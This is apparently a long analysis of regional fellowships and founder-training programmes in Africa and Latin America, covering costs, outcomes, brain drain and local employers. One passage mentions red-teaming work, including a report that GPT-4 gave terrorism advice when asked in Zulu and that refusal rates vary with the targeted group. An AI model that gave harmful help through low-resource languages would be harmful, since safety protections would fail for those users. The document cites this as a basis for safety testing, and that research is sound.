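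Without a share of places reserved for Africans, a programme in Africa can easily become less African over time. PIBBSS is now running a second fellowship in Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027, with about 20 places and the same $3,000 a month. It accepts applicants from all countries but is aimed mainly at researchers who have or are near a doctorate, whereas the earlier programme also invited outstanding undergraduates. The new fellowship is good for Cape Town as a hub, although PIBBSS was already a partner, so it doesn't show that the city is attracting new organisations. The benefit to recent African graduates is less clear.

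### Latin America, Buenos Aires and BASE

Like ILINA, the LATAM Research Fellowship is limited to one region. Its organisers planned to match Latin American students and professionals with experienced researchers for 12 weeks, starting with five mentors in governance and two in alignment. Each mentor would lead a team and meet it for an hour a week, or 12 hours in total. This would take little of each mentor's time but leave the fellows to work out a lot on their own. The plan didn't include a stipend, so the fellowship would suit people who can already support themselves.

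The BASE Fellowship is a remote programme for Black researchers. It isn't strictly regional, because a rule like this can admit someone from Atlanta and exclude someone from Tunis. It may be a good way to make the field less white, but a funder who wants to build up research in Africa would need to ask how many fellows live there.

A scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires was more local than any of these. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina* reproduces the description of a $77,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for six months of scholarships at the university's Institute of Computer Science. The organisers, Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martínez Suñé, planned to pair students with established researchers at the same university. No results seem to be public.

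One advantage of this design over both ILINA and Cape Town is that the mentors are still nearby when the money runs out. They can supervise a thesis, hire an assistant or teach the next year's students, and a computer scientist who spends six months mentoring a safety project may start working on safety too. The design depends on a few established researchers being willing to take part, and the student group in Rio couldn't find even one professor to supervise such work. A funder could start by asking computer science departments in Nairobi, Accra and Kampala whether anyone would take on a student. Where someone agrees, spending $77,000 there might achieve more than spending it on flying people to a fellowship.

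## Training founders and advocates for work in their own countries

Much work in animal welfare and global health depends on local knowledge and contacts, and a project will probably stop if its founder moves abroad. Programmes in these fields therefore often train people to start an organisation in their own country, or to do more good from a job they already have there.

These fields also have few local jobs to train people for. Animal Advocacy Africa, which trains people to help farmed animals, studied careers across the continent and found few formal openings. It ranked government work, earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate) and founding a charity as the best paths, none of which requires a vacancy at an existing animal charity.

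Research fellowships can be judged by papers and job offers, but for founders what matters is whether the organisation is still running after its first grant and whether it has changed anything for the people or animals it was meant to help. Animal Welfare League's *AWL 2025 Year-In-Review and 2026 Plans* shows what success can look like. The charity, which Animal Advocacy Africa had supported earlier, helped develop Ghana's first national standards for poultry welfare and got eight companies to commit to cage-free eggs.

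### Six organisations from 39 trainees

Animal Advocacy Africa used to advise organisations but switched to training individuals in late 2023. The first cohort drew 293 applicants, 20 of whom started an eight-week introduction (Animal Advocacy Africa, 2024). Eleven of them then tried out a small project of their own, and nine took another eight-week course to plan a full-time organisation.

The second cohort ran from November 2024 to April 2025. Of 406 applicants, 19 started a seven-week introduction and 18 finished it. The organisers invited ten to a nine-week advanced course, which all ten completed. They had dropped the trial project after feedback from the first cohort, which shortened the programme but meant they no longer saw participants run a small project before helping them plan a larger one.

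The two cohorts led to six organisations, the first four of them founded by people from the first cohort:

- **SHARED (Ghana)** is working with the Ministry of Health on rules for stunning animals before slaughter.
- **SSI (Uganda)** has drafted welfare guidelines for chickens and fish, which government agencies are reviewing.
- **Aquatic Futures Africa (Uganda)** worked with fish farmers but closed after its pilot.
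- **Lumera (Zambia)** campaigns for companies to stop using eggs from caged hens.
- **Sanuvia (Nigeria)** is preparing a policy response to a planned $2.5 billion expansion by the meat company JBS.
- **AWASH (Ghana)** aims to improve conditions on tilapia farms. Its founder moved there from Britain, so even this programme doesn't only train people for their own countries.

Five out of six is a good survival rate, but most of the organisations are young. By September 2025, none of the draft rules had become law. Lumera had one conditional commitment, from a restaurant chain that uses 100,000 to 150,000 eggs a year, roughly the output of 500 hens. Animal Advocacy Africa had first reported the chain's use as 50,000 trays a week. At 30 eggs to a tray, that would be 78 million eggs a year, at least 500 times the correct figure. Animal Advocacy Africa attributed the error to a miscommunication,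 took responsibility and corrected its review.

### What the multiplier of 1.5 means

Animal Advocacy Africa measures its results in "importance- and counterfactual-adjusted placements", a method it took from the charity Animal Advocacy Careers. A placement counts for more if the role is important, and for less if the person would probably have found similar work anyway. In its published totals, Animal Advocacy Africa values each full placement at $30,000 and triples the value for founders, because they create an organisation as well as filling a role. It then divides the total by what the programme cost.

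| Running total | 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted placements | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Value before tripling founders | $126,000 | $219,000 |
| Value after tripling founders | $279,000 | $568,000 |
| Programme costs | $103,000 | $240,000 |
| Programme costs and seed grants | $156,000 | $369,500 |
| Multiplier without seed grants | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Multiplier with seed grants | 1.8 | 1.5 |

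Donors should use the lower multiplier, since the new organisations could hardly have started without the grants. It was below the programme's goal of adding two dollars of value for every dollar spent. This value is an estimate of what the new people are worth to the movement, not money saved or earned, and it doesn't measure how many animals are better off.

Founders account for 92% of the final $568,000. Tripling their value added $349,000, so they must have been worth about $174,500 before tripling, and everyone else about $44,500. Without the tripling, the programme would have produced $219,000 of value at a cost of $369,500, a multiplier of 0.6. It would break even if the founders' value were multiplied by about 1.9 instead of 3.

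The factor of three came from expert feedback to Animal Advocacy Careers, and it could be much too high or too low for a new charity in Zambia. In 2024 it also applied to the founders of Aquatic Futures Africa, which closed within about a year. Animal Advocacy Africa calls its total conservative because it leaves out volunteer projects and some early-stage ones. It had hoped to estimate the new organisations' effects on animals directly in 2025, which would have been much more informative, but adjusted placements were still its main measure that year.

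The newer spending looks less productive so far. Between the two reviews, costs including grants rose by $213,500 and estimated value rose by $289,000, a multiplier of about 1.35. The multiplier may improve, because the second cohort's organisations were only a few months old.

Animal Advocacy Africa now ends its reporting year in September. It doesn't seem to have published a review for the year to September 2026, so its latest detailed results are more than a year old.

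### What went wrong

Aquatic Futures Africa closed because its two founders couldn't agree. Animal Advocacy Africa is helping both founders find other work and now wants to match co-founders more carefully. An early closure isn't necessarily a bad result. In an interview with Coefficient Giving about Charity Entrepreneurship, the incubation programme behind Suvita, organisations that carry on too long with middling results were described as the real failures.

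SHARED's problem was more worrying because its project was going well. It ran out of seed money before it found another funder, and Animal Advocacy Africa had to cover the gap until a grant arrived from Animal Charity Evaluators, which funds animal groups. A funder who pays only for pilots can easily lose successful projects this way.

Animal Advocacy Africa also admits that it took too long to hire two people, that its research methods were weak and that staff spent a lot of effort finding information in its operational and financial systems. Two co-founders left their executive roles during the year, which probably made these problems worse. Participants rated one-to-one support from staff as the most valuable part of the programme, so losing experienced staff could harm it more than it would harm a taught course.

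### Fewer new charities, more advocates

Despite these results, Animal Advocacy Africa no longer plans to incubate a new cohort every year. It thinks the African movement can absorb only so many new organisations at once, and that some good advocates shouldn't run one. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* similarly guesses that fewer than 5% of people are suited to founding a non-profit. Animal Advocacy Africa had already been more selective, choosing eight founders from 699 applications, or just over 1%.

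It is trying a free career course, individual advice and a fellowship for Nigeria, where animal farming is industrialising quickly. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed a Nigeria Fellowship in 2026 that matches this plan. The fellowship has one track for people who want to start something and another for those seeking jobs in organisations, policy or industry. Fellows can work remotely but spend a week together in Nigeria.

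Other African programmes also train people who already have a profession. The One Health and Development Initiative (OHDI) chose mid-career fisheries and aquaculture specialists from 11 African countries for its 2026 AFIWEL Fellowship. They help run OHDI's fish welfare work in their own countries. Fellows don't have to found an organisation, and an official who already inspects fish farms may achieve more than a new charity with no contacts. But fellows may have little influence over the employers they go back to.

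In global development, the Africa Jobs Fund advertised in 2026 for someone to run a fellowship for future manufacturing founders, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. Unlike a hen welfare campaign, a successful factory can pay for itself, but it needs far more capital to start.

International programmes cannot always replace regional ones. Animal Advocacy Africa helped one international programme, Kickstarting for Good, find African applicants. None got a place, although the organisers thought some were very talented.

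### Twenty founders in Latin America

Theory of Change Makers, funded by Open Philanthropy, trains founders in Spanish-speaking Latin America. The Laboratory of Social Entrepreneurship, a new organisation founded by Verónica Suárez, runs it part-time over a year, with six months of training and six of follow-up. Suárez argues that people adapt a programme faster in a country they know, that founders need less money where living costs are low, and that having to work through research in a second language excludes capable people.

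Nearly 200 people from 19 countries applied to Theory of Change Makers, which chose 20 of them through an application form, trial tasks and interviews. Those chosen had an average of about 14 years of professional experience. Many applicants proposed organisations that would tackle poverty, education, health and the environment together. The organisers had to explain why a new charity should concentrate on one intervention, and virtually all the candidates were persuaded. This is a good reason not to reject people because their first proposal is too broad.

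For the last and hardest interview question, the organisers told every candidate about the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and briefly explained cost-effectiveness. They then asked how the candidate would persuade a donor who was choosing between the foundation and the organisation the candidate hoped to start. In one of the answers the organisers liked best, the candidate conceded that nets save lives but pointed out that somebody had once taken a risk on the foundation too.

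That is a reasonable case for a small pilot grant. Suppose a $65,000 pilot has a one in ten chance of producing an organisation that spends $1 million a year and does 50% more good per dollar than bed nets. The expected gain is worth $50,000 a year in donations to the foundation, so the pilot would pay for itself in 16 months. But if the organisation would do less good per dollar than bed nets, diverting donations to it from the foundation does harm on balance.

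Suárez doubts that Latin American organisations can match the best charities recommended by GiveWell, because Africa has lower costs and larger problems. The Latin American organisations could still be worth starting if they attract money that would never have gone to bed nets, for example from local donors or a ministry of education. The interview question would be more useful if it also covered where the money would come from.

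By spring 2026, the cohort had produced eight organisations. Theory of Change Makers estimates that three of the health projects would cost $312 to $982 per year of healthy life saved. The founders based their budgets on local prices and took the expected benefits from studies done elsewhere, and the AI model Claude helped with the calculations. Suárez says the team checked every spreadsheet cell but probably missed some mistakes. These are planning estimates, and the pilots could change them a lot.

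### Choosing people from more countries

The organisers deliberately spread the 20 places across nine nationalities and 11 countries of residence, although they had more strong candidates from a few countries. Five fellows were the only ones from their country, which suggests that the other 15 came from four countries. The policy therefore affected at most a quarter of the places.

A commenter who had worked in India suggested starting with a few countries instead, because new organisations near one another can share advice, staff and resources. Suárez agreed that this was a trade-off, but wanted a presence in more countries from the start because the programme was the first of its kind in the region. Suárez hopes to build clusters later.

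Most of Animal Advocacy Africa's early participants came from Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda, and none came from Ethiopia, Senegal or Cameroon. The organization considered advertising in local languages to reach countries like those three, but its Nigeria fellowship will test whether concentrating on one country produces better results.

Concentrating on a few countries matters more for founders than for researchers. Researchers from ten countries can share a mentor and read the same papers, but founders from ten countries may need a lawyer and ministry contacts in each one. A programme could start with two or three countries and keep a few places for exceptional people from elsewhere. If it wants fellows from more countries, it could use nationality to decide between candidates of similar quality, and record how often it passed over someone with a higher score.

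### What founders need after the course

Stipends make up nearly half the budget of the Cape Town fellowship. Animal Advocacy Africa sought $270,000 to close its 2026 budget gap, but only $20,000 of that was for participants' stipends, while $90,000 was for grants to new and existing projects.

Theory of Change Makers had no group of donors ready to provide seed money when its first founders finished, though it has since started to create one. Many of the founders had planned their organisations while working full time. According to the Laboratory of Social Entrepreneurship's fundraising pages, LUNAVA, which offers therapy to women going through menopause in Mexico, has raised $61,888 from four supporters towards its goal of $70,631. DeNovo, which opposes the killing of male chicks in Chile, has raised $30,000 of its $62,563 goal, all from one supporter. If the other six organisations need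 similar amounts, the cohort's pilots will cost more than $500,000.

Funders should therefore decide how many organisations they can support before they decide how many people to train. A programme with $150,000 for grants could spend it all on six $25,000 pilots, or it could fund four and keep $50,000 to support the best one or two through a gap like the one that nearly stopped SHARED. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Updates from the Movement Grants Program* reports that Animal Advocacy Africa made two grants totalling $21,000 to SHARED and Lumera, so even fairly small sums can keep a project going.

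A new organisation also needs a legal way to receive money, sign contracts and employ people. Registration can take months, and Animal Advocacy Africa listed how it handled its American registration among its mistakes in 2024. In the meantime, a fiscal sponsor can hold the money. SHARED does this for AWASH, and the Laboratory of Social Entrepreneurship relies on a host, Anti Entropy. A sponsor in the same country knows the local rules on tax and employment, but it needs sound accounts and enough staff to take on someone else's project. Programmes could pay a local lawyer and a part-time accountant to serve all the founders in one country for the first year. They should also get each pair of co-founders to agree in writing who makes which decisions, and what happens to the money and the name if one of them leaves.

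## Planning what fellows do next: moving to a hub or working at home

Founders finish their training with an organisation to run, but research fellows usually finish without an employer, though they have a poster or paper and a mentor's good opinion. They can look for a job in a hub, work remotely for an organisation based in one, join a university or government at home, or start a local group. Organisers should ask applicants which of these they want before designing the programme, because three months of preparation for a job in London is little help to someone who hopes to advise a ministry in Accra.

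### Four routes and what each one needs

| Route | What has to be in place | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Job in a hub | A reference that employers trust, a work visa, money for the move | The visa or the sponsor falls through |
| Remote job for a hub organisation | An employer that can legally pay someone abroad, reliable power and internet, some experience | The contract ends and the fellow has no colleagues nearby |
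| University or government post at home | A vacancy, and a boss who wants the work done | The post never appears, or turns into a different job |
| New local group | A founder who will stay, a legal host, at least a year's money | The volunteers find paid work elsewhere |

A job in a hub offers the most colleagues and probably the best supervision. PIBBSS lists Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and Google among the places its past fellows have gone, though it gives no numbers. Visas are the obvious obstacle, even for some posts that allow remote work. Anthropic offers its safety fellowship in San Francisco, London and Ontario, or remotely within the United States, so a Kenyan who won a place probably couldn't do it from Nairobi.

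Some remote jobs are open worldwide. In a 2025 job listing, *Fellow*, Safe AI Forum offered $80,000 to $140,000 a year for 6 or 12 months of work from anywhere. That is at least twice the monthly rate of the Cape Town stipend. But the job was for people who already had expertise in AI safety and governance, so it may suit a fellow better as a second job than as a first. Time zones also matter, since in winter Accra keeps the same time as London, while Nairobi is 11 hours ahead of San Francisco.

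Fellows can only take a post at home if someone is hiring. The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship wrote on Manifund that demand for AI safety researchers was growing at three South African universities, but didn't say how many vacancies there were. Government openings can also disappear. South Africa's communications minister withdrew the country's draft AI policy in April 2026, according to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026). A fellow who had trained to help carry out the policy would have had to wait or find other work.

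Founding a new group is the easiest route to start on because it doesn't require a job opening, but it may be the hardest to earn a living from. One such group, AI Safety Zambia, founded in 2026, tests leading AI models for weaknesses and collects reports from the public about AI scams and deepfakes. Fellows who found groups need much the same help as charity founders.

### Fitting in, building in parallel or reshaping

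A Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work in Latin America in 2026 sorted it into three approaches. The first is to fit into northern labs, fellowships and think tanks. The second is to build parallel institutions, with the region's own models and computing power, on the theory that people can't shape what they don't possess. The third, which the researcher prefers, is to remake northern methods so that they serve the region and also change the global agenda. Brazil's modernists of the 1920s called this kind of approach *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, meaning that they would digest foreign influences instead of copying or refusing them.

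LatamGPT, a language model coordinated from Chile and trained on text from the region, is the clearest example of building in parallel. The researcher could find no systematic safety tests of it. The best example of the third posture is MiJaBench, from a group at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. It uses red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, in both English and Portuguese. The group found that how often a model refuses harmful requests can change sharply depending on which minority the requests target, which would be useful for any company that sells a chatbot to know.

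The case for this kind of work is partly technical. Safety training tends to work less well in languages with little text to train on, and fixes made in English often don't carry over. A Hausa or Guaraní speaker can therefore find failures that a team in San Francisco would miss. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) mentions that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this is weak evidence about today's models, but repeating the test on them would be a good first project for a South African fellow.

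The advantage is much weaker for research on the inner workings of neural networks, and AI companies can hire native speakers by the hour. A fellow could also do the third posture's work from London, so it isn't a fifth route. Doing it at home requires an employer, and Latin America has few. The Buenos Aires community has a couple of hundred members and publishes research, but mostly through hackathons and workshops. The researcher found no university lab in Latin America devoted to technical alignment and concluded that the pipeline still mostly sends people out of the region.

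### The brain-drain objection

If that is also true in Africa, a regional fellowship may harm the region it is meant to help. The organisers look for a country's most capable graduates, whose education its taxpayers often paid for, and give them the training, contacts and references they need to leave. When a Ghanaian fellow takes a job in London, the donor counts it as a success, but Ghana loses someone who might have advised its government or taught future students.

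*Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, reports that a third of the doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated and that 91% of Ethiopian-born people with doctorates live abroad. A tiny field is more vulnerable to emigration than medicine, because if a country has five people working on AI safety, one departure removes a fifth of them.

Universities can also lose people who never leave the country. In *Challenges and strategies for the internationalization of higher education*, a study of East African universities, an Ethiopian professor calls international engagement "brain drain for Africa and brain gain for the West". A participant from Dakar adds that foreign funders place research outside the universities and hire away their well-trained staff. A remote job at $80,000 a year could have the same effect, since the fellow would stay in Dakar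 but the university would lose a lecturer.

### What happened in countries that skilled people left

The chance to leave can persuade people to train, so counting departures doesn't show emigration's full effect. Batista and colleagues looked for studies that could separate cause from coincidence, usually by following what happened after another country suddenly changed its visa rules.

The review's main example is Filipino nurses. The United States made more visas available to foreign nurses between 2000 and 2006, and 26,835 nurses left the Philippines for America. In that time 113,775 new nurses qualified, a net gain of 86,940. The review also puts the gain at nine new nurses for each one who moved, but these totals imply about four, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Yang, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *International Migration*, add that most of the extra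 nursing students had switched from other subjects. Total graduates still rose, because nursing students were more likely to finish.

Similarly, when the United States raised its limit on skilled-worker visas, more Indians studied computer science than could get a visa. A 10% rise in Indians' US earnings from migration raised employment in India's IT industry by 5.8%. Some emigrants came home when their visas ran out and helped move IT work to India.

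The most relevant finding for research fellowships is that when an African scientist trained in the United States returns home, colleagues who never left publish 12% more because they gain better access to knowledge and contacts. This effect depends on the scientist having a department to return to. In a department of ten people who each write one paper a year, it would mean about one extra paper a year.

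Emigration has also harmed the countries people leave. In Italy, a large (one standard deviation) rise in emigration among young skilled people after a recession cut the creation of new firms by 4.8%. In Eastern Europe, firms' labour costs rose by 7% and their productivity fell by 6% when the region's graduates could suddenly work further west, though these effects faded as the firms adjusted. Researchers in the same countries also had fewer foreign collaborations, because the people with the contacts had moved.

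Batista and colleagues think that a country is more likely to gain under certain conditions:

- Leaving pays well but is uncertain, so that many people train and only some go.
- Schools and universities can expand to teach them.
- The home economy has work for those who stay or return.
- Emigrants keep up their ties, or come back.

In the World Bank's *How does high-skilled emigration affect countries of origin?*, David McKenzie, another of the reviewers, describes a case where the second condition fails. Some countries fix the number of medical school places, so nobody can train to replace the doctors who leave. The reviewers also warn that most of the evidence comes from large middle-income countries such as India, Mexico and the Philippines. Poor or fragile countries may do worse.

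### Whether AI safety would follow the same pattern

The first condition clearly holds for AI safety. Jobs at the hubs pay far more than most African salaries, and very few applicants get one. Training is harder to expand because it depends on a small number of mentors, though introductory courses can grow quickly.

The main difficulty is finding relevant work at home. A Filipino nurse who doesn't get a visa can look for work in a local hospital, but a Ghanaian who has studied AI safety may find nobody to hire them. Suppose the hope of a place abroad leads 50 Ghanaians to take a course. Five emigrate, two of whom would otherwise have worked on AI policy in Accra. Ghana gains overall only if more than two of the other 45 use what they learned at home, which is easy if local jobs exist but may be impossible otherwise. General skills reduce the loss, since someone who learned to train neural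 networks can use that skill at a bank.

The research is therefore good evidence that emigration need not impoverish a country, but it doesn't justify a programme that sends three people a year to London and builds nothing at home. Some donors will reply that they are trying to prevent a global catastrophe and that fellows should work wherever they can do most to prevent it. That position is consistent, and Olympiad medallists who moved abroad did produce several times as much mathematics as those who stayed. But donors who hold it shouldn't advertise the programme as a way to build up Kenya.

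Forbidding fellows to leave would be a bad remedy because they have the most at stake. In five countries, top students who emigrated earned 53% to 600% more than before. Paying for fellows to keep ties with home and to return seems better. AIMS South Africa's *AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship* (2025) is one model, though it is for science rather than AI safety. Candidates apply at the same time for a year at Imperial College London and for the following year in Cape Town, so they have the second job arranged before they leave.

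Fulbright fellowships require people to go home after studying in the United States, and researchers in their home countries cite returning fellows 90% more than a comparison group. Returning graduates can still struggle to find work if they have no local experience. Argentina has tried both bringing researchers back and keeping links with those abroad, with what *Integration between the knowledge diaspora and their country of origin* calls "varying degrees of success". A fellowship could start more cheaply by paying each alumnus who has emigrated to supervise one student at their old university.

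### Who could employ a fellow in Africa

AI Safety South Africa, which ran the Cape Town fellowship, is one of the few African organisations that pays people to work in the field. It won $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute to study how to evaluate AI systems reliably, in addition to its $117,000 from Open Philanthropy. If employing one person cost, say, $40,000 a year, the two grants together would cover six people for a year. Its staff have run two courses with more than 100 participants each, completed four paid research tasks for the institute and written a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

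Leo Hyams, the director of AI Safety South Africa, reports helping at least ten people make major career changes. Examples include an engineer at BlueDot Impact and a MATS fellow, both with organisations outside South Africa. AI Safety South Africa has probably been renamed the Cape Institute for Safe AI, since donation pages under the two names have the same description and fiscal sponsor.

Fellowships create some jobs. *Research Manager*, an August 2026 advertisement from Principles of Intelligence, offered £6,000 for work on the next Cape Town cohort, as a trial for a full-time post. This is a sensible first step for an alumnus. But if running fellowships is the main local job for people who have finished one, the region will mostly train people to run more fellowships. Funders should track how many alumni do research or policy work at home.

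The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is a larger prospect. It opened on 28 September 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). The University of Cape Town runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, with funding from the Canadian and British governments' development programmes. Government funding is valuable in itself because a field that depends on one or two foundations can collapse when they change their priorities.

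The University of Cape Town lists places at the Hub for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. A South African honours degree is a year of study after a first degree, so most of these places come before a research fellowship rather than after it. A fellow who wants to stay in Cape Town could compete for the doctoral place or for work as a research assistant. Adding two or three postdoctoral posts would make the Hub a much more useful destination for fellows and give the honours students someone to learn from.

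Nigeria has at least two groups with confusingly similar names, and neither looks able to hire fellows yet. AI Safety Hub Nigeria, founded in 2025, offers a free four-week online course and coaching for applications to foreign fellowships. It planned to open hubs at four to six universities in its first year, and it wants to bring bootcamps to Nigeria so people don't have to travel. It has a leadership team of six but is still seeking funding for that first year.

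AI Safety Nigeria runs a monthly training series and has started reading groups at two universities. It relied on volunteers and raised little or no unrestricted money in the year before its appeal, but it persuaded the head of Nigeria's IT development agency to give the keynote at the country's first AI safety summit. If the agency would take on a fellow for six months, that may be more useful to the fellow than another course. A funder interested in Nigeria could pay for the placement and ask both groups to nominate candidates.

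### Plans for African institutions, and what has happened since

Two sets of proposals from 2025 would create more places to work. In May, Wiaterek and colleagues wrote for the Brookings Institution that the Africa AI Council, which the 40-country Smart Africa alliance had just set up, should immediately convene a working group of African experts. They wanted the council to then create a permanent task force to check AI systems in use, study local risks and help countries build their own teams. They argued that a regional body could act faster, since plans for national AI governance often run to two years or more.

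*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes a five-point plan that includes policy based on human rights, an African AI Safety Institute, public education, an early-warning system for fake content with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum. The institute would test models built in Africa and, if it could get enough computing power, leading foreign ones too. That would be hard, because Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The paper reports that only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety or reliability, though its data end in 2023.

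Cecil Abungu, who coordinates ILINA, helped write both proposals, and the Brookings paper names ILINA as one of the hubs to build on. This overlap is natural in a small field, but a donor should know about it before treating the two papers as separate endorsements.

Some of this has since happened. The Global Center on AI Governance followed the white paper with a multi-year grant that set up the Hub in Cape Town. In October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority and AICE Africa launched a centre to assess and certify AI systems. The centre's testing laboratory was still a proposal (allAfrica, *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, 2026). Neither the Hub nor the centre has the continental mandate that the white paper proposed.

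South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, has suggested that the BRICS group of emerging economies create its own mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI (Whitehead 2026, *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*). Such a mechanism would need people who can test models, but a fellow looking for work next spring can't count on it for a job.

### Different ideas of the main danger

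A fellow who does find a local post may end up working on something the donor didn't have in mind. Most EA funders of AI safety stress catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping somebody make a biological weapon. The white paper focuses on harms that Africans already face or soon could: police surveillance, election deepfakes, mobile-money scams, abuse of women online, lost call-centre jobs and electronic waste. It mentions loss of control, but mainly in connection with drones and stolen weapons.

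Jonathan Shock, who introduced the Hub at its launch, said that "much of global AI safety work has focused on existential risks" and drew attention to neglected African problems (UCT News, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). Chinasa Okolo, another of the Brookings writers, told the audience that mainstream AI safety often leaves out the realities of the Global South (iAfrica). The Brookings paper is closer to the EA view and includes human extinction among the possible outcomes.

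African governments have a practical reason for their order of priorities, since they can regulate a lender or a mobile-money company but have little say over how an American lab trains its next model. EA funders can answer that human extinction would kill Africans too, and that far more people already work on deepfakes than on loss of control over AI. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead fellows to different jobs.

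The work overlaps more than the priorities do. Testing whether a model helps with a scam in Yoruba takes much the same skills as testing whether it helps with a weapon in Yoruba. The Brazilian researcher sees a similar overlap between gradual disempowerment and Latin America's long-standing fear of depending on foreign technology. A development agency and an AI safety foundation could therefore share the cost of one post at the Hub, with the agency paying for half the week on fraud and disinformation and the foundation paying for the other half on dangerous capabilities.

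## Judging whether a programme widened the pool

A regional fellowship has widened the pool if more capable people from the region end up doing valuable work than would have done so without it. Before collecting any data, organisers need to decide who counts as coming from the region, and whether "valuable work" means only paid research or also includes, for example, a civil servant in Accra persuading a ministry not to buy an unsafe system.

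It also matters whether the programme enlarged the whole field or only one region's share of it. If a Ghanaian fellow displaces an equally good Canadian, the field has one more Ghanaian but is no bigger or better. A donor who wants the field to look more like the world should count this as a success, but one who wants more research shouldn't.

### What the published reports measure

Reports on these programmes contain five sorts of outcome, which get harder to measure as one goes down the table.

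| Outcome | Regional programmes that report it |
|---|---|
| Activity, such as people taught | Nearly all, though ILINA gives no cohort sizes |
| Satisfaction | Condor Camp, Future Academy, the South African summit |
| Career intentions | Condor Camp, Future Academy, the Bogotá hackathon, the Abuja conference |
| Placements in jobs or further training | Condor Camp and Animal Advocacy Africa with numbers, ILINA with examples |
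| Contribution to the field | Animal Advocacy Africa, mostly as an estimate |

Comparable schemes for African researchers also tend to report activity. J-PAL Africa's *Six Years of the African Scholars Program* (2025) describes a scheme that has spent about $2 million on 71 research projects and reached 107 economists in 15 countries. The account quotes grateful scholars and names two who later joined J-PAL's wider research network. J-PAL is best known for testing policies with randomised trials, but its account of the scheme has no comparison group.

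Career intentions are easy to misread. At the end of Future Academy, 92% of fellows reported changing their careers in a way they expected to do more good. Impact Academy asked its rejected applicants the same question, and 71% of those who replied also reported such a change. If those replies are a fair guide to what fellows would have done without the course, about three quarters of the reported change would have happened anyway.

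Placement figures are better evidence, but only when the programme defines a placement and says how many graduates the figure is based on. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but doesn't say what counts as impactful or how many graduates it asked. The Talos Fellowship reports its placement figure as 58 of 83 alumni. Both examples come from *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit by an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety.

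Hardly anyone measures contribution directly. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) credited its online course with five adjusted placements. It defines one as roughly the effect of making a top candidate "materialize out of nowhere" and take an average job at an effective animal charity. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses a similar unit, "quality-adjusted research years". These units let a donor compare different kinds of programmes, but they depend on somebody's judgement of how valuable a person's work will be. For a regional programme, it may be more informative to list what alumni have produced, such as a draft regulation that a ministry adopted or a benchmark that other researchers use.

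### Why success rates are unreliable

The simplest problem is that cohorts are small. In a cohort of ten, one person's good luck raises the success rate by ten percentage points. Organisers can do little about this except combine results from several years, and they will be keener to publicise a lucky year than an unlucky one.

People who did well are also more likely to answer a survey. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, evaluated AI Safety Camp, where teams of newcomers do research projects. The camp's organisers commissioned the work, and Arb's directors are alumni of the camp. Only 24 participants, about a tenth of the total, answered the survey. Four of them, or 17%, thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the others, the true figure is four in 249, or 1.6%.

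Even a complete survey would rely on participants' guesses about what they would otherwise have done. Someone who has just enjoyed a free week with new friends may give the programme too much credit, and someone who has since got a good job may prefer to credit their own talent. Another eight respondents to the AI Safety Camp survey said the camp had nudged them towards work they were already heading for, and an evaluator has to decide how much credit to give the camp in each case.

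Organisers also choose people who look likely to succeed. Because the response rate was low, Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from three earlier camps. They found 21 who had first published on AI or AI safety after their camp, not counting the camp project itself. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight, which lowered the estimate from 21% to 8%. Even 8% may be too high, since some of the eight might have been about to get research experience elsewhere.

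Displacement is harder to detect because employers, rather than alumni, have the evidence. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that came close to addressing it. It reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an employer to hire someone the employer wasn't otherwise considering. She suggests asking hiring managers who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied, which would take five minutes per hire.

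Displacement doesn't make a placement worthless. A commenter on the audit pointed out that fellowships save employers the work of finding and assessing people.

A short follow-up can undercount or overcount the people a programme brings into the field. After six months, some fellows who will enter the field haven't yet, and some who have entered it will soon leave. Ryan Kidd of MATS says the programme's most important results, such as new organisations, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. Fellows in Accra or Lusaka may need longer, since they have fewer local jobs to apply for and may have to wait for a visa.

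### From cost per participant to cost per result

Condor Camp's week in South Africa shows how much these problems matter to a donor. The calculation starts with the $61,004 Condor Camp reports spending on 24 participants.

1. **Cost per participant:** $61,004 / 24 = $2,542.
2. **Cost per person who reached a later stage of selection for a fellowship or entry-level job:** two people did, so $61,004 / 2 = $30,502.
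3. **Cost per person who got that far because of the camp:** $30,502 / *c*, where *c* is the share of those successes that the camp caused.

Nobody knows *c* for this camp, but we can try figures from other programmes. In Condor's latest Brazilian cohort, 82% thought they probably wouldn't have achieved similar results without that camp. At AI Safety Camp, eight of the 21 apparent successes (38%) still counted after a closer look. For BlueDot's courses, 80,000 Hours assumed a share of about 10%.

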